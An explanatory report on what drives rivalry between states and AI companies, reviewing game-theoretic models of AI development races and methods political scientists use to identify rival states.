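# What makes states and firms rivals in AI development: geography, computing power, data and markets

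## Rivalry, races and the four candidate causes

Rivalry in AI development is a lasting relation between two states, or two firms, that build or promote artificial intelligence (AI). Each singles out the other as a competitor or threat and acts with it in mind. Few pairs of AI actors are rivals in this sense. Echevarria (2026), in *What is Strategic Rivalry?*, counts three rivals of the United States (China, Russia and Iran) among the many states, some of them allies, that it competes with every day. Of the three, only China has companies whose AI models come near the best American ones. Rivalry is also rare among firms. OpenAI, whose chatbot ChatGPT set off the AI boom, has had many imitators but one "arch-rival", Anthropic, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s giant IPO puts the heat on OpenAI*.

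Four kinds of closeness could explain why some pairs of states or firms become rivals and others don't: two actors may be near each other geographically, draw on the same computing power, train on the same data or sell to the same customers. Nobody has compiled a standard dataset of AI rivalries, so much of the evidence comes from research on hostile states, firms in older industries and, in one case, college basketball.

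### Competition, rivalry and race

Competition requires only that several parties want something that not all of them can have. A chatbot maker in a crowded market can lose users without knowing or caring which competitor took them. The United States and its allies also compete, over exports and influence, but US officials do not draw up plans around any one ally.

Rivalry begins when a particular opponent matters more than the rest. OpenAI recently cut prices for business customers, which Mint describes as a move to undercut Anthropic specifically. The standard for states is stricter. In *Strategic Rivalries in World Politics*, Colaresi, Rasler and Thompson reserve the term "strategic rivalry" for pairs whose decision-makers see each other as both competitors and enemies who pose some military threat. They judge this by what leaders perceived at the time, not by counting armed clashes. France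 and Germany do not qualify after 1955 because, although they compete for leadership of the European Union, neither regards the other as a danger. Israel and Lebanon do not qualify either, since Israeli leaders may fear attacks launched from Lebanese soil without regarding the Lebanese state as much of a competitor. The United States and the Soviet Union clearly qualify during the Cold War, as do the United States and China, whose rivalry Echevarria dates from 1949 to 1972 and again from the Taiwan crisis of 1996.

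Strategic rivals, states that single each other out as enemies, opposed each other in 58 of 75 wars (77.3%), according to the chapter *Defining and identifying strategic rivalries in world politics* (2008). Some of that follows from the definition, because leaders who expect a war tend to call the other side an enemy. Still, rival pairs are a very small fraction of all possible pairs of states.

Firms don't threaten each other with armies, so "rivalry" has to mean something weaker in business than it does between states. Kilduff, Elfenbein and Staw, in *The Psychology of Rivalry*, define it as a subjective relation that makes the stakes of a contest feel higher than they objectively are. They add that one side can feel it while the other does not. Findings about rivalry between firms therefore can't be assumed to apply to states, or the reverse.

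An AI race is a contest in which developers gain by being first or ahead, and so feel pressure to speed up. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) uses a mathematical model to specify when this happens. Developers work through a number of steps towards a large final prize, collect small benefits on the way, and move faster if they skip safety precautions. With a prize of 10,000, a benefit of 4 per step and 100 steps to go, the prize is worth 100 per step, far more than the benefit, so developers are in a race. If the same prize is a million steps away, it is worth only 0.01 per step, and developers do better by focusing on this year's products.

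Rivalry and racing can each occur without the other. Peru and Ecuador were rivals for well over a century over an unclear boundary and access to the Amazon, but neither could win by finishing something first. A dozen laboratories could race for a prize without any of them caring which of the others was closest behind.

The leading American AI firms are plausibly both rivals and in a race. In November 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained of a "race dynamic in the fog of war", meaning that the companies cannot see well enough what the others are doing (TheWrap, *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe*).

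The United States and China are the usual example of rival states. In 2024 a US commission that reports to Congress recommended a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites that recommendation as part of an American race narrative, but judges that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, the stage beyond AGI. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* says Chinese developers are racing to make other kinds of progress, because of constraints on their industry and Beijing's priorities. A passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) goes further, calling the US–China race in significant respects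 a fiction and saying the real race to AGI is mostly between companies based in the United States. *The Great AI Game* (Späth, 2026) disagrees, arguing that for these two states the loss from coming second compounds. On the available evidence, American leaders feel pressure to hurry, while the case that Chinese leaders feel it about AGI is much thinner. American leaders' belief that they are in a race is still enough to speed up American development, even if China is not racing to AGI.

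### The actors in late 2026

The United States and China are well ahead of everyone else in AI. According to Späth, the United States has roughly three-quarters of the world's AI-ready computing capacity, China has 15% and the European Union has around 5%. Other states mostly host AI or buy it. The United Arab Emirates is planning a campus with 5 gigawatts of data centres that American cloud companies will use, and Saudi Arabia is building on a smaller scale. CNA's *US-China AI race* (2026) reports that both powers are courting Southeast Asia for AI partnerships. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that Xi Jinping, China's president, has offered developing countries open-source AI and a shared cloud platform.

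Private companies build the AI systems, and in 2025 they held 80% of global AI computing capacity, up from 40% in 2019. The American leaders are OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded. The best-known Chinese developers are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.AI and the internet group Alibaba. According to Späth, France's Mistral is the only company outside the United States and China that makes a frontier model (one among the most capable available). The companies' ranking shifts quickly. OpenAI's revenue was nearly triple Anthropic's in 2025. For 2026, Mint gives a forecast of $53 billion for Anthropic and $35 billion for OpenAI, though the two count sales through cloud partners differently.

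### Four candidate drivers

A driver is a feature of a pair of states or firms that makes rivalry between them more likely or more intense. For each kind of closeness, there is a proposed explanation of how it might do this.

Geography is a candidate cause of rivalry because neighbours meet more often, have more to quarrel over and can reach each other with force. Peru and Ecuador sent patrols and set up small camps in land whose boundary was unclear, and the crises of 1981, 1991 and 1995 each began with a military movement into that land. Location can matter in AI too, because models travel over networks but depend on hardware in particular places. A large share of the world's advanced chips comes from Taiwan, whose disputed status already raises fears of a war between the United States and China.

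Compute is the processing power, mostly from specialised chips in data centres, that developers use to train and run AI. It can lead to rivalry in two ways. First, developers compete for chips because one can't use a chip that another has booked. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, expects access to computing power increasingly to decide which companies gain an advantage. Second, a state or firm that depends on someone else's chips can lose access to them, as Chinese companies have found since the United States began restricting exports of the most powerful AI chips in 2022. Rules of 16 November 2026 now also limit Chinese companies' use of such chips over a network, according to ПРАЙМ's *Bloomberg* (2026), a Russian summary of Bloomberg's reporting.

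Data works differently because training on a dataset does not use it up. Qian points out in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that American and Chinese laboratories do the first stage of training largely on the same, mostly Western, internet. If shared data causes rivalry, it must do so through copying and exclusion. A developer that can learn cheaply from a leader's work narrows the leader's advantage, and the leader responds by shutting that developer out. The clearest case is distillation, training one model on the outputs of another, which the US government accuses several Chinese companies of doing on an industrial scale.

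Market overlap, the extent to which two actors sell to the same customers, can create rivalry because each may lose customers to the other. Economists call it business stealing when a competitor's research wins over a firm's customers. Anthropic and OpenAI both sell AI agents that write software. According to Mint, the biggest customers account for an unusually high share of agent revenue, so losing even one hurts. A looser version applies to states, since American companies may not win back a government that adopts Chinese AI systems.

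### The sign of the effect

The same closeness can also produce cooperation, learning or mutual dependence. A large body of research in psychology and sociology finds that similarity makes people like each other and cooperate, but Kilduff and colleagues expected, and found, that it increases rivalry among competitors.

There are examples of the friendlier outcome for all four drivers. France and Germany are now allies, though they share a border as they did when they were enemies. Much of Europe relies on American cloud services, which causes friction but has not made the two sides strategic rivals. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete, but they share information with one another about attempts to distil their models. Firms that compete in many markets sometimes hold back from attacking each other because they fear retaliation, a pattern researchers call mutual forbearance. Kilduff and colleagues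 suspect that these firms still feel rivalry. If they are right, a quiet market is poor evidence that the firms in it are friendly.

Sometimes the same pair reaches both outcomes within weeks. *Five ways the US and China clash over AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the United States and China agreed at a Washington summit in late September 2026 to open a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. The new limits on remote use of chips followed in mid-November.

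Rivalry can also affect its candidate causes. American export controls are a product of the rivalry with China, and they reduce how much hardware the two countries have in common. Someone who compared pairs today might find that rivals share few chips and conclude that sharing chips prevents rivalry, even though the rivalry came first. Researchers therefore have to estimate whether each driver increases rivalry, reduces it or has no effect.

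### The pair and the overlap score

The unit of analysis is a pair of two states or two firms, which researchers call a dyad. Ten developers make 45 pairs, and the task is to explain why a few of those pairs are rivals.

A study of college basketball supports counting this way. Kilduff and colleagues asked student sportswriters at 73 American universities to rate, from 0 to 10, how strongly their team regarded each other team in its conference as a rival. Players and coaches at a smaller set of schools largely agreed with the writers. Differences in how much rivalry teams felt in general explained 4.6% of the variation in scores. Differences in how much rivalry a team attracted from everyone explained 26.2%, mostly because strong teams attract more. The particular relation between two teams explained 50.4%, and the rest was noise. Oregon State, for instance, gave the University of Oregon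 a 10, although its average score for opponents was 5.5 and Oregon's average from opponents was 5.25. Nearness partly explained why particular teams were rivals. Every extra hundred miles between stadiums went with a score about 0.4 points lower, and being in the same state went with a score about 2.4 points higher.

If rivalry in AI works the same way, a ranking of developers by strength will miss much of who treats whom as a rival. But AI may differ, because teams in a conference have to play one another, whereas firms and states have some choice of opponent, and AI developers are far more unequal than the teams are.

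Distance between two actors is easy to measure in miles. For chips, data and customers the question is how alike two actors' mixes are, and for that a standard tool is the overlap score. List each actor's shares across the same set of categories, then take the cosine of the two lists:

overlap = (sum of a × b) / (√(sum of a²) × √(sum of b²))

where a and b are the two actors' shares in each category. The result is 1 if the mixes are identical and 0 if the actors have no category in common.

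In an invented example, one firm earns 80% of its revenue from coding tools and 20% from consumer chatbots, and a second earns 20% and 80%. The top of the fraction is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. Each firm's squared shares add up to 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68, and multiplying the two square roots gives 0.68 again. The overlap is 0.32/0.68, or about 0.47. A third firm with a 50/50 split would score about 0.86 against either of them.

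The overlap score has three limits. It doesn't account for size, so a giant firm and a start-up with the same mix score 1. It also depends on where the analyst draws the categories. If the first firm sells its coding tools only to large companies and the second only to individual programmers, splitting that category in two cuts the score from 0.47 to about 0.24, even though neither firm's business has changed. Finally, the score is the same in both directions, while dependence usually isn't, so it can't show that the European Union needs American cloud companies far more than they need it.

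### What turns on the answer

Rendall and colleagues warn that a race to AGI could push states to cut safety precautions, and that it could raise the risk of war and end with humans losing control of the technology. Governments that want to ease the race could change how close the rivals are in several ways, but each could backfire.

Separating supply chains is the clearest example of a measure that could either ease rivalry or worsen it. If the United States and China are hostile because they fight over the same chips, two independent chip industries would remove a source of conflict. But China refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, which chipmakers need, and used its hold on critical minerals as leverage in the 2025 tariff dispute, while the United States can withhold advanced chips. If that mutual dependence restrains both governments, separation would remove the restraint. A shared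 data centre could likewise give two states a common interest in keeping it running, or let the host put pressure on the other by threatening to shut it down.

Dividing markets would help only if two firms are rivals because they lose customers to each other. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI before either company had much of a market to lose, and a rivalry that began that way might outlast any division of customers. Qian raises a similar doubt about states. She argues that how far ahead of China Americans want to be depends less on measured capabilities than on how threatened they feel. If she is right, new sharing arrangements between states might do little to reduce either the fear or the hurry.

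## What models of an AI race predict about closeness

Game theorists have built several models of AI races in which developers trade safety for speed. These models predict how recklessly developers who already compete will build AI. The developers don't choose their rivals, so the models bear only indirectly on who becomes whose rival. Closeness could enter the models through who competes with whom, how much each developer can take from the other, how evenly matched the two are, and how much each can see of the other's work.

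### The race game

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) sets out the game that much of the later work builds on. Two developers race for a prize B, which stands for supremacy in some area of AI. In each round, each developer chooses SAFE or UNSAFE. A safe developer pays a cost c and moves at speed 1, finishing in W rounds. An unsafe developer avoids that cost and moves at a higher speed s, finishing in W/s rounds. In every round, the two also split a small market income b in proportion to their speeds.

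A developer that skips safety precautions takes two risks. Customers may find out, in which case it earns no market income that round. And a disaster may wipe out everything it has earned. The probability of disaster is p for a developer that never takes precautions, and proportionally less for one that takes them some of the time.

The published values are c = 1, b = 4, s = 1.5, B = 10,000 and W = 100, with customers finding out half of the time. The average payoffs per round follow from these:

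- Two safe developers finish together and get half the prize each, which is 5,000 over 100 rounds, or 50 a round. Each also gets 2 in market income and pays 1 for safety. That makes 51.
- A safe developer facing an unsafe one never wins the prize. Its market income is 4 when customers catch the rival and 1.6 when they don't, or 2.8 on average. After the cost of safety it keeps 1.8.
- The unsafe developer in that pair wins the whole prize in about 67 rounds, which is 150 a round, and averages 1.2 in market income. It keeps the total only if no disaster happens, so it expects 151.2 × (1 − p).
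- Two unsafe developers split the prize at the faster speed, for 75 a round, plus 1.5 in market income. Each expects 76.5 × (1 − p).

| Own choice, rival's choice | p = 0.2 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.7 | p = 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe, safe | 51 | 51 | 51 | 51 |
| Safe, unsafe | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Unsafe, safe | 121.0 | 75.6 | 45.4 | 30.2 |
| Unsafe, unsafe | 61.2 | 38.3 | 23.0 | 15.3 |

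Two developers each get a payoff of 51 if both are safe and 76.5 × (1 − p) if both are unsafe, so safety is better for both when the risk p is above about 0.33. At a risk of 0.5, though, each gets a higher payoff from being unsafe whatever its rival does (75.6 against 51 if the rival is safe, 38.3 against 1.8 if it is unsafe). This is a prisoner's dilemma, because both would prefer to be safe together. Above a risk of about 0.66, being safe becomes the better reply to a safe rival, but being unsafe is still the better reply to an unsafe one, so each developer's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

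Han and colleagues model a population of 100 players in which anyone may meet anyone. Instead of reasoning all this out, players tend to copy others who earn more. The practice that usually takes over is the one that earns more when half the players follow each. At that split, safe players average (51 + 1.8)/2 = 26.4, and unsafe players average (151.2 + 76.5)/2 × (1 − p), or about 113.9 × (1 − p). The two are equal when p is about 0.77, so when p is between 0.33 and 0.77, unsafe development spreads although everyone would be better off without it.

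That upper threshold is hard to move. Han and colleagues added players who start safe and then copy their opponent's last move, a strategy that sustains cooperation in many other games. It makes no difference in a short race, because such a player loses the first round to an unsafe opponent, and with it the whole prize. Even if customers caught every unsafe developer in every round, the threshold would fall only from 0.77 to 0.76, because a caught developer loses that round's market income but can still win the prize. More competitors raise the threshold, to 0.94 with five developers in each race, because one unsafe developer is enough to take the prize from the others.

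The result depends on the length of the race. With a million rounds to go, market income is nearly all that counts, and safe players do better in an evenly split population at any level of risk, even below 0.33, where everyone would earn more by cutting corners. Competition for today's customers should barely affect how developers behave in the short race, where the market income that two safe developers share is 2 out of 51 a round, but in the long race that income is most of what they are competing for.

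Players in these simulations follow fixed rules, but in laboratory versions, people (*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026)) and language models (*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026)) choose round by round, so they can react to being behind.

### Competing only with neighbours

In a population where any player may meet any other, no player is closer to one player than to another. Cimpeanu and colleagues put the same game on networks, where each player races only against the players it has ties to and adds up its earnings from all those races. From time to time, a randomly chosen player looks at one neighbour, and the more that neighbour earns, the more likely the player is to copy it.

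They compared a fully mixed population with two networks. One was a lattice, a grid of 1,024 players with four neighbours each. The other was a scale-free network of 1,000 players, who also averaged four ties, but most had few and a handful, the hubs, had very many.

Players on a lattice, each with eight neighbours, behaved almost exactly like players in the fully mixed population. So in this game, being near some players and far from others does not make anyone more or less careful.

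Scale-free networks reduced unsafe play in the short race over a wide range of risk levels. The reduction was larger in networks where a player's competitors often also competed with each other. Unsafe play was still common when the risk of disaster was only a little above 0.33. In long races, the same networks encouraged unsafe play. This mostly raised everyone's earnings because the risk was low, but unsafe play sometimes continued at risk levels where safety would have been better.

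Some arithmetic suggests why hubs matter. If the risk is 0.5 and everyone starts out safe, a hub with 40 ties earns 40 × 51 = 2,040. A neighbour with four ties that turns unsafe earns 4 × 75.6, or about 302. That is more than the 204 it earned before but far less than the hub earns, so players who compare the two will still copy the hub. If the hub turns unsafe and its neighbours follow, its income drops to 40 × 38.25 = 1,530. A hub therefore does best by being safe, and its neighbours copy it.

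Cimpeanu and colleagues also tested this by making some players always play safe, starting with the best connected. In short races, making these hubs safe sharply reduced unsafe play among everyone else. Making 10% of players safe had very little effect in a fully mixed population, where every player interacts with every other.

But the benefit of hubs nearly vanishes when each player's earnings are divided by its number of ties. The hub in the example then earns 51 and the unsafe neighbour 75.6, so players copy the neighbour.

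Which version fits AI better depends on what a tie is worth. When players add up their earnings, every tie is a separate race with its own prize of 10,000. That could describe a company that sells into forty markets. It doesn't fit a few laboratories competing to be first to AGI, because a laboratory can win that prize only once, however many competitors it beats. For the leading developers, the version that divides earnings seems to fit better, and in that version the network has almost no effect.

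Ties in this paper also determine both whom a player competes with and whom it can copy. Cimpeanu and colleagues assume that these are the same players, but in AI they often won't be. Two companies can compete for the same customers while hiding their methods from each other, and a university group can copy a company it never competes with. Among the candidate drivers of rivalry, market overlap gives developers something to compete for, while common data and published research mostly give them something to copy. A measure that combined competition and copying would make it impossible to tell which one was responsible for an effect.

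Cimpeanu and colleagues generated the ties by computer. In one type of network, each new player formed ties with two existing players, and was more likely to choose those that already had many. The researchers say they can't be sure what network connects real AI developers. They had no data on observed pairs, and their model doesn't explain why a tie forms. Applying the result requires knowing which developers actually compete, which learn from each other, and whether a few have far more ties than the rest.

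### What the 2026 models add

Several newer models leave out the network and represent two or a few developers in detail. Their results differ in ways that matter for closeness.

The risk of disaster is one example. In the basic game, a disaster hurts only the developer that cut corners. Han and colleagues also analysed a version in which careful opponents lose their earnings too, and found little change in short races. With the values above, the threshold moves from 0.768 to 0.774. A careful developer that has lost the race makes only 1.8 a round, so it has almost nothing to lose in a disaster.

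Shared risk matters much more if both firms are already earning good profits. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that keep developing until they decide to stop for good. The more advanced firm's technology sets the chance of a disaster, which would end both firms' profits. Suppose another month of development would raise a firm's future profits by 2% but carries a 3% chance of ending them. The firm would rather stop, as long as its rival stops too. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both will have stopped by the time the danger outweighs the gain, because the first to stop knows that the other will see this and have no reason to continue alone.

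If the news travels slowly, a race can sustain itself forever. When each firm thinks its rival will probably never stop, every equilibrium (an outcome that neither firm would leave on its own) ends in disaster. At middling levels of trust, faster detection can at first make things worse, because each firm loses less by waiting for proof that the other has stopped. Distrust from past hostility could therefore cause a race even between developers who share no chips, data or customers.

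#### How much each can take from the other

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, asks how much delay a laboratory will accept for the sake of safety. An extra month lowers the risk of catastrophe because safety research has longer to work. A laboratory accepts the month only if the risk it removes is above a hurdle:

hurdle = N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

Here N is the number of laboratories and r is their monthly discount rate, or how strongly they prefer money sooner. κ (kappa) measures how much finishing early improves the odds of winning the commercial prize, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. With three laboratories, r = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the hurdle is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month. If the three acted as one, the hurdle would be 0.25%, because one of them would get the prize however slowly they all went. Most of the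 hurdle therefore comes from business stealing, meaning each laboratory's chance to take the prize from the others.

Gan chose κ so that laboratories put half of their compute into research that makes models more capable. That figure drops to 8% if the prize's share falls from a half to a quarter, and rises to 95%, the most the model allows, if the share increases to three-quarters. These numbers come from an illustrative scenario in which full-speed development has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

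*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches a more complicated answer than this account, in which developers who can take more from each other race harder. In its model, each firm's profit grows at a rate α with its own progress and shrinks at a rate β with its rival's, so β measures how much the two hurt each other. Safety research advances at a speed g, which is a fraction of the firms' top speed. Firms risk disaster only if they get ahead of safety research, and keeping level with it is called "pacing".

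In the simplest case, that chance is constant. If it is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms can't sustain pacing. If it is above (1 − g)α, they can, and endless racing is no longer an equilibrium. In between, both racing and pacing are possible. If g = 0.5 and α = 2, for example, pacing becomes possible at a chance of 0.9 per unit of time when the firms hurt each other only slightly (β = 0.2), and at 0.5 when β = 1. In both cases, endless racing stops being an equilibrium above 1.

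Firms that do each other more harm can agree to slow down at lower levels of risk, because a race in which each cancels much of the other's gain isn't worth much to either. But a firm still has reason to race if its rival will race regardless. More overlap between firms therefore widens the range of risk levels in which the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

The two papers make different predictions because each laboratory in Gan's model sets its research share once, while the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model watch and respond to each other. The second model resembles mutual forbearance between firms that meet in many markets. Which model describes AI better is an empirical question that depends largely on what developers can see of each other's work.

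#### Hidden capabilities

AI companies often have stronger models in-house than the ones they sell. Fudenberg and Koh model this as a lag between building a capability and releasing it, during which the rival doesn't know about it. If two firms are pacing themselves at a fraction g of full speed, one that secretly speeds up gains a lead equal to the lag × (1 − g). With a six-month lag and g = 0.5, that is three months of full-speed work, and the rival can't win it back by racing afterwards. Pacing fails at low risk whatever the lag, survives at middling risk only if the lag is short enough, and holds at high risk even if the lag is long. Fudenberg and Koh suggest having an outside evaluator work inside each company.

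Gan considers complete openness, in which every laboratory publishes its findings at once. In the model, no laboratory can then get ahead, and each one's research moves all of them forward, so they slow down as much as a common rule would make them. Real laboratories publish late and leave things out, and each delay gives the publishing laboratory a head start. Complete and partial sharing of data may therefore have opposite effects on the race, and only partial sharing is common among the leading companies.

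#### Closeness in capability, and the number of competitors

Two developers can also be close in the sense that neither is far ahead. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause. A race between them is the only stable outcome mainly when they are nearly level and each fears the other winning more than it fears losing control of the technology. When the gap is larger, the leader may prefer to pause, while the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake. A mutual pause is easier when the winner would gain a smaller advantage or when there is doubt about whether superintelligence is possible. If this is right, shared chips or data could intensify a race by letting a laggard draw level.

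The number of competitors also affects whether firms race. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find a critical market size above which firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. They also argue that splitting an industry among more firms raises the risk, because a fixed pool of resources shifts from safety to speed. In Gan's scenario, research takes 11% of compute with two laboratories, 50% with three and 95% with four. Two developers may therefore race because of everyone else in the field, and comparing pairs would miss this unless the comparison also counted the other competitors.

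### Predictions to test

Testing these predictions requires measuring whom a developer treats as a rival separately from how much safety it gives up for speed. The models predict the second outcome.

1. Having near rather than distant competitors should make no difference to how careful developers are, as long as all have about the same number of ties. Ties should matter only where a few developers have far more than the rest and earn something extra from each.
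2. Pairs that are level in capability should cut more corners than pairs with a clear leader. If shared chips and data work mainly by closing the gap, their effect should fade among pairs with equal gaps.
3. Competition for today's customers should strongly affect developers who think supremacy is far off, and hardly affect those who think it is close.
4. Where developers can't see each other's progress, more market overlap should make them faster. Where they can, some overlapping pairs should hold back together.
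5. Full and immediate sharing of research should slow a pair down, and late or partial sharing should do so much less.

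## How to tell who treats whom as a rival

To find out whether closeness causes rivalry, a researcher needs to identify rivals without using closeness as a criterion. If the researcher counts two firms as rivals whenever they sell to the same customers, market overlap will explain rivalry perfectly, but only because the definition guarantees it.

Political scientists have spent decades working out how to identify rival states, so it makes sense to start with their rules and then ask what other evidence could show rivalry over AI.

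### The rule for states

The standard list of rival states comes from William Thompson, Kentaro Sakuwa and Prashant Hosur Suhas, in their book *Analyzing Strategic Rivalries in World Politics*. Garfinkel, Linask and Zylkin (2025), in *Rivalries, War, and Trade*, use the list to study how rivalry affects trade, and they describe three conditions that a pair must meet:

- Each side sees the other as an enemy and considers how it will respond to any action.
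- Each poses some threat to the other, so that military conflict is possible.
- The two are "in the same league", meaning that each could do something about the other's threat and thinks the threat worth its attention.

Estonia and Russia fail the last condition. Estonia may well regard Russia as an enemy, but the two don't see each other as competitors.

Two states are rivals when a dispute between them has dragged on until their leaders regard the other side as a persistent problem that could lead to a military clash. Thompson and his co-authors judge this pair by pair, from the historical record and from governments' statements. Where officials within a government disagreed, the researchers go by the views of those who controlled foreign policy. They don't take the feelings of ordinary citizens into account.

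The rule doesn't mention computing power, data or customers, so researchers can compare the list with those drivers without circular reasoning. But the rule counts only actors of broadly similar strength as rivals, so a finding that rivals tend to be evenly matched would partly follow from the definition.

Thompson and his co-authors also sort rivalries into four types, and more than half of rivalries belong to more than one:

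- In a positional rivalry, states compete for influence or prestige, in a region or worldwide. The current rivalry between the United States and China is an example.
- In a spatial rivalry, they contest a territory, as Serbia and Kosovo have since 2008.
- In an ideological rivalry, they contest the merits of political, economic or religious systems. The earlier US–China rivalry, during the Cold War, was of this type.
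- In an interventionary rivalry, one state interferes inside another to gain influence or reduce a threat, as Turkey has in Syria since 2011.

Spatial rivals are usually neighbours, because states mostly fight over land near their borders. A test of geographic closeness that combines all four types of rivalry will therefore find some effect almost automatically. Positional rivalry is the more useful type for AI, since two states can compete for rank from opposite sides of the world.

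#### How rare rivalry is

The list contains 184 rivalries for 1950 to 2019. Garfinkel and colleagues matched it to trade data on 195 countries, in which each observation covers a pair of countries in one year. They found a rivalry in 7,325 of about 1.85 million observations, or under 0.5%. Armed conflict occurred in 5.75% of the observations with a rivalry and 0.03% of those without one, so it was nearly 200 times as common when there was a rivalry. Even so, 61% of the pairs that were ever rivals never fought during the period.

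Such low rates make it hard to identify rivals automatically. A program that declared no pair to be rivals would be right more than 99% of the time. Suppose a better program catches 90% of true rivals and wrongly flags 2% of other pairs. In 100,000 observations, about 400 would be rivalries. The program would find about 360 of them but also wrongly flag about 2,000 others, so only about 15% of its flags would be correct. Anyone who uses software to find AI rivals among all the world's states therefore has to check the results by hand.

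#### What the list leaves out

The list doesn't show how intense a rivalry is. Garfinkel and colleagues estimate this by counting how many of the four types apply, assuming that rivals with more to quarrel about are harder to reconcile. The list also doesn't cover cooperation, so they add data on defence alliances.

Each rivalry appears once, with no record of who feels it more strongly. The newest version partly fixes this, according to peacesciencer's *Thompson et al. (2021) Strategic Rivalries, 1494-2020*, a guide for users of a statistics package that includes the data. It marks a rivalry as "principal" if it is the main one for both states and as "asymmetric principal" if it is the main one for only one. For instance, Russia's main rival is the United States, but the main rival of the United States is China.

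The list ends in 2020, before ChatGPT, so it can show that two states were rivals before the AI boom, but not that they are rivals over AI.

### Counting military disputes instead

An older approach counts the occasions on which two states threatened or used force against each other, rather than asking what their leaders thought. *Why Enduring Rivalries Do—or Don't—End* (Cox 2010) takes its cases from a list by the political scientist Scott Bennett, which requires five such disputes over 25 years with a clear issue connecting them. *The New Rivalry Dataset* (Klein, Goertz and Diehl 2006) extended the most widely used list of this kind to 2001. It also added criteria beyond the number of disputes in a period, with more emphasis on whether the disputes are linked.

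Counting past disputes is easier to repeat than judging whom leaders see as rivals, but it can be circular. Miller (2019) points out in *This Functionality is Now in {peacesciencer}* that a researcher who defines rivals by their past disputes and then finds that rivals have more disputes may have found only a tautology. India and Pakistan have been in some militarised dispute for around 70% of their existence, so their past disputes predict future ones whatever the cause. Colaresi and colleagues add that a strategic rivalry can form without any military dispute, in which case counting disputes can't help explain how it formed.

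The choice of method greatly affects which states count as rivals. Cox reports a comparison of six datasets. The largest, by Klein and colleagues, had 290 rivalries, and only 23 appeared in all six. Klein and colleagues count the United States and Haiti as rivals because American troops occupied Haiti, but Colaresi and colleagues don't, because the US government never thought Haiti a threat.

For AI, the approach based on perceptions is better. Governments have competed over AI through licences and sanctions, so a count of military disputes would miss nearly all of this rivalry.

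### Hostile events in the news

Another way to measure hostility is to count hostile events in news reports. GDELT, a database that software compiles from news around the world, records which country did what to which other country. Aizenman, Desbordes and Saadaoui (2026), in *Bilateral Conflict Risk and Trade*, use it to build a monthly indicator of how much of the interaction between two countries is hostile. They split the hostility into four layers: fighting, military posture, tension related to sanctions and trade, and routine diplomacy, such as formal protests.

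Splitting hostility into layers matters because most of what the database records as hostile is routine diplomacy, which had no measurable effect on trade. According to the researchers, governments have steadily replaced military pressure with economic pressure over the past decade. *Quantifying Trade Destruction from Bombs & Bullets vs. Taxes and Sanctions* (2026), Econbrowser's summary of their work, describes the US–China confrontation as overwhelmingly economic, so an index that counted only military events would miss most of it.

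GDELT's software often codes ordinary dealings as hostile, most often for allies that trade a lot with each other and get heavy news coverage. The raw data could therefore make America's closest partners look like its rivals. Aizenman and colleagues correct for this by calibrating the indicator against a second event dataset that people have checked.

Researchers disagree about whether this kind of data can show who is hostile to whom. Aizenman and colleagues separate each country's actions toward the other so that they can tell aggression from retaliation. Chevalier, Crozet and colleagues (2026), in *Trade under Tensions*, also start from GDELT but ignore direction because they find that the database often gets the actor and the target wrong. For each pair of countries, they measure the share of news-agency reports about the pair that are negative in tone, and the number of reports about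 the pair relative to reports about either country's dealings with the rest of the world.

Suppose agencies publish 1,000 reports in one month about countries A and B, 600 of them negative, and 4,000 about either country's dealings with others. The negative share is 0.6 and the relative attention is 0.25. For A and C there are only 10 reports, 8 of them negative, and again 4,000 about either country's dealings with others. The negative share is higher, at 0.8, but the relative attention is only 0.0025. Relations between A and C are bad but get little attention. Rivalry requires a country to single out its opponent, so a researcher would need both numbers to identify it.

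A newer method uses a language model to compile the events. *Measuring Geopolitical Alignment and Economic Growth* (2025) does this with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for the years 1960 to 2024. For each pair of countries and each year, the model searches for events in six categories, including economics, security and territorial disputes, and scores each event from −10 (maximum conflict) to +10 (maximum cooperation).

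Hindsight could bias the scores. The model that scores US–China relations in 1995 was trained on text about what happened afterwards, whereas the rule for strategic rivalry relies on what leaders thought at the time. *Measuring Geopolitical Alignment and Economic Growth* has the model check events against outside sources, which guards against invented events but not against hindsight in the scores.

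All three measures cover states, not companies, and they mix all subjects together, so a quarrel over fishing counts the same as a quarrel over chips. A researcher could keep only the events that concern AI, but many of those would be restrictions on chips, which would again build computing power into the outcome.

### Strategies and speeches

Government documents and speeches come closest to what the rule for states requires, because they can show whom leaders regard as an adversary. Each expresses one government's view of another, so a researcher can code each government's view separately. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) finds that American foreign policy increasingly identified China as the central strategic competitor in AI. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes a House Republican who told a hearing that the United States is "in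 an arms race with China", and reports that both parties want to stop China from dominating the field.

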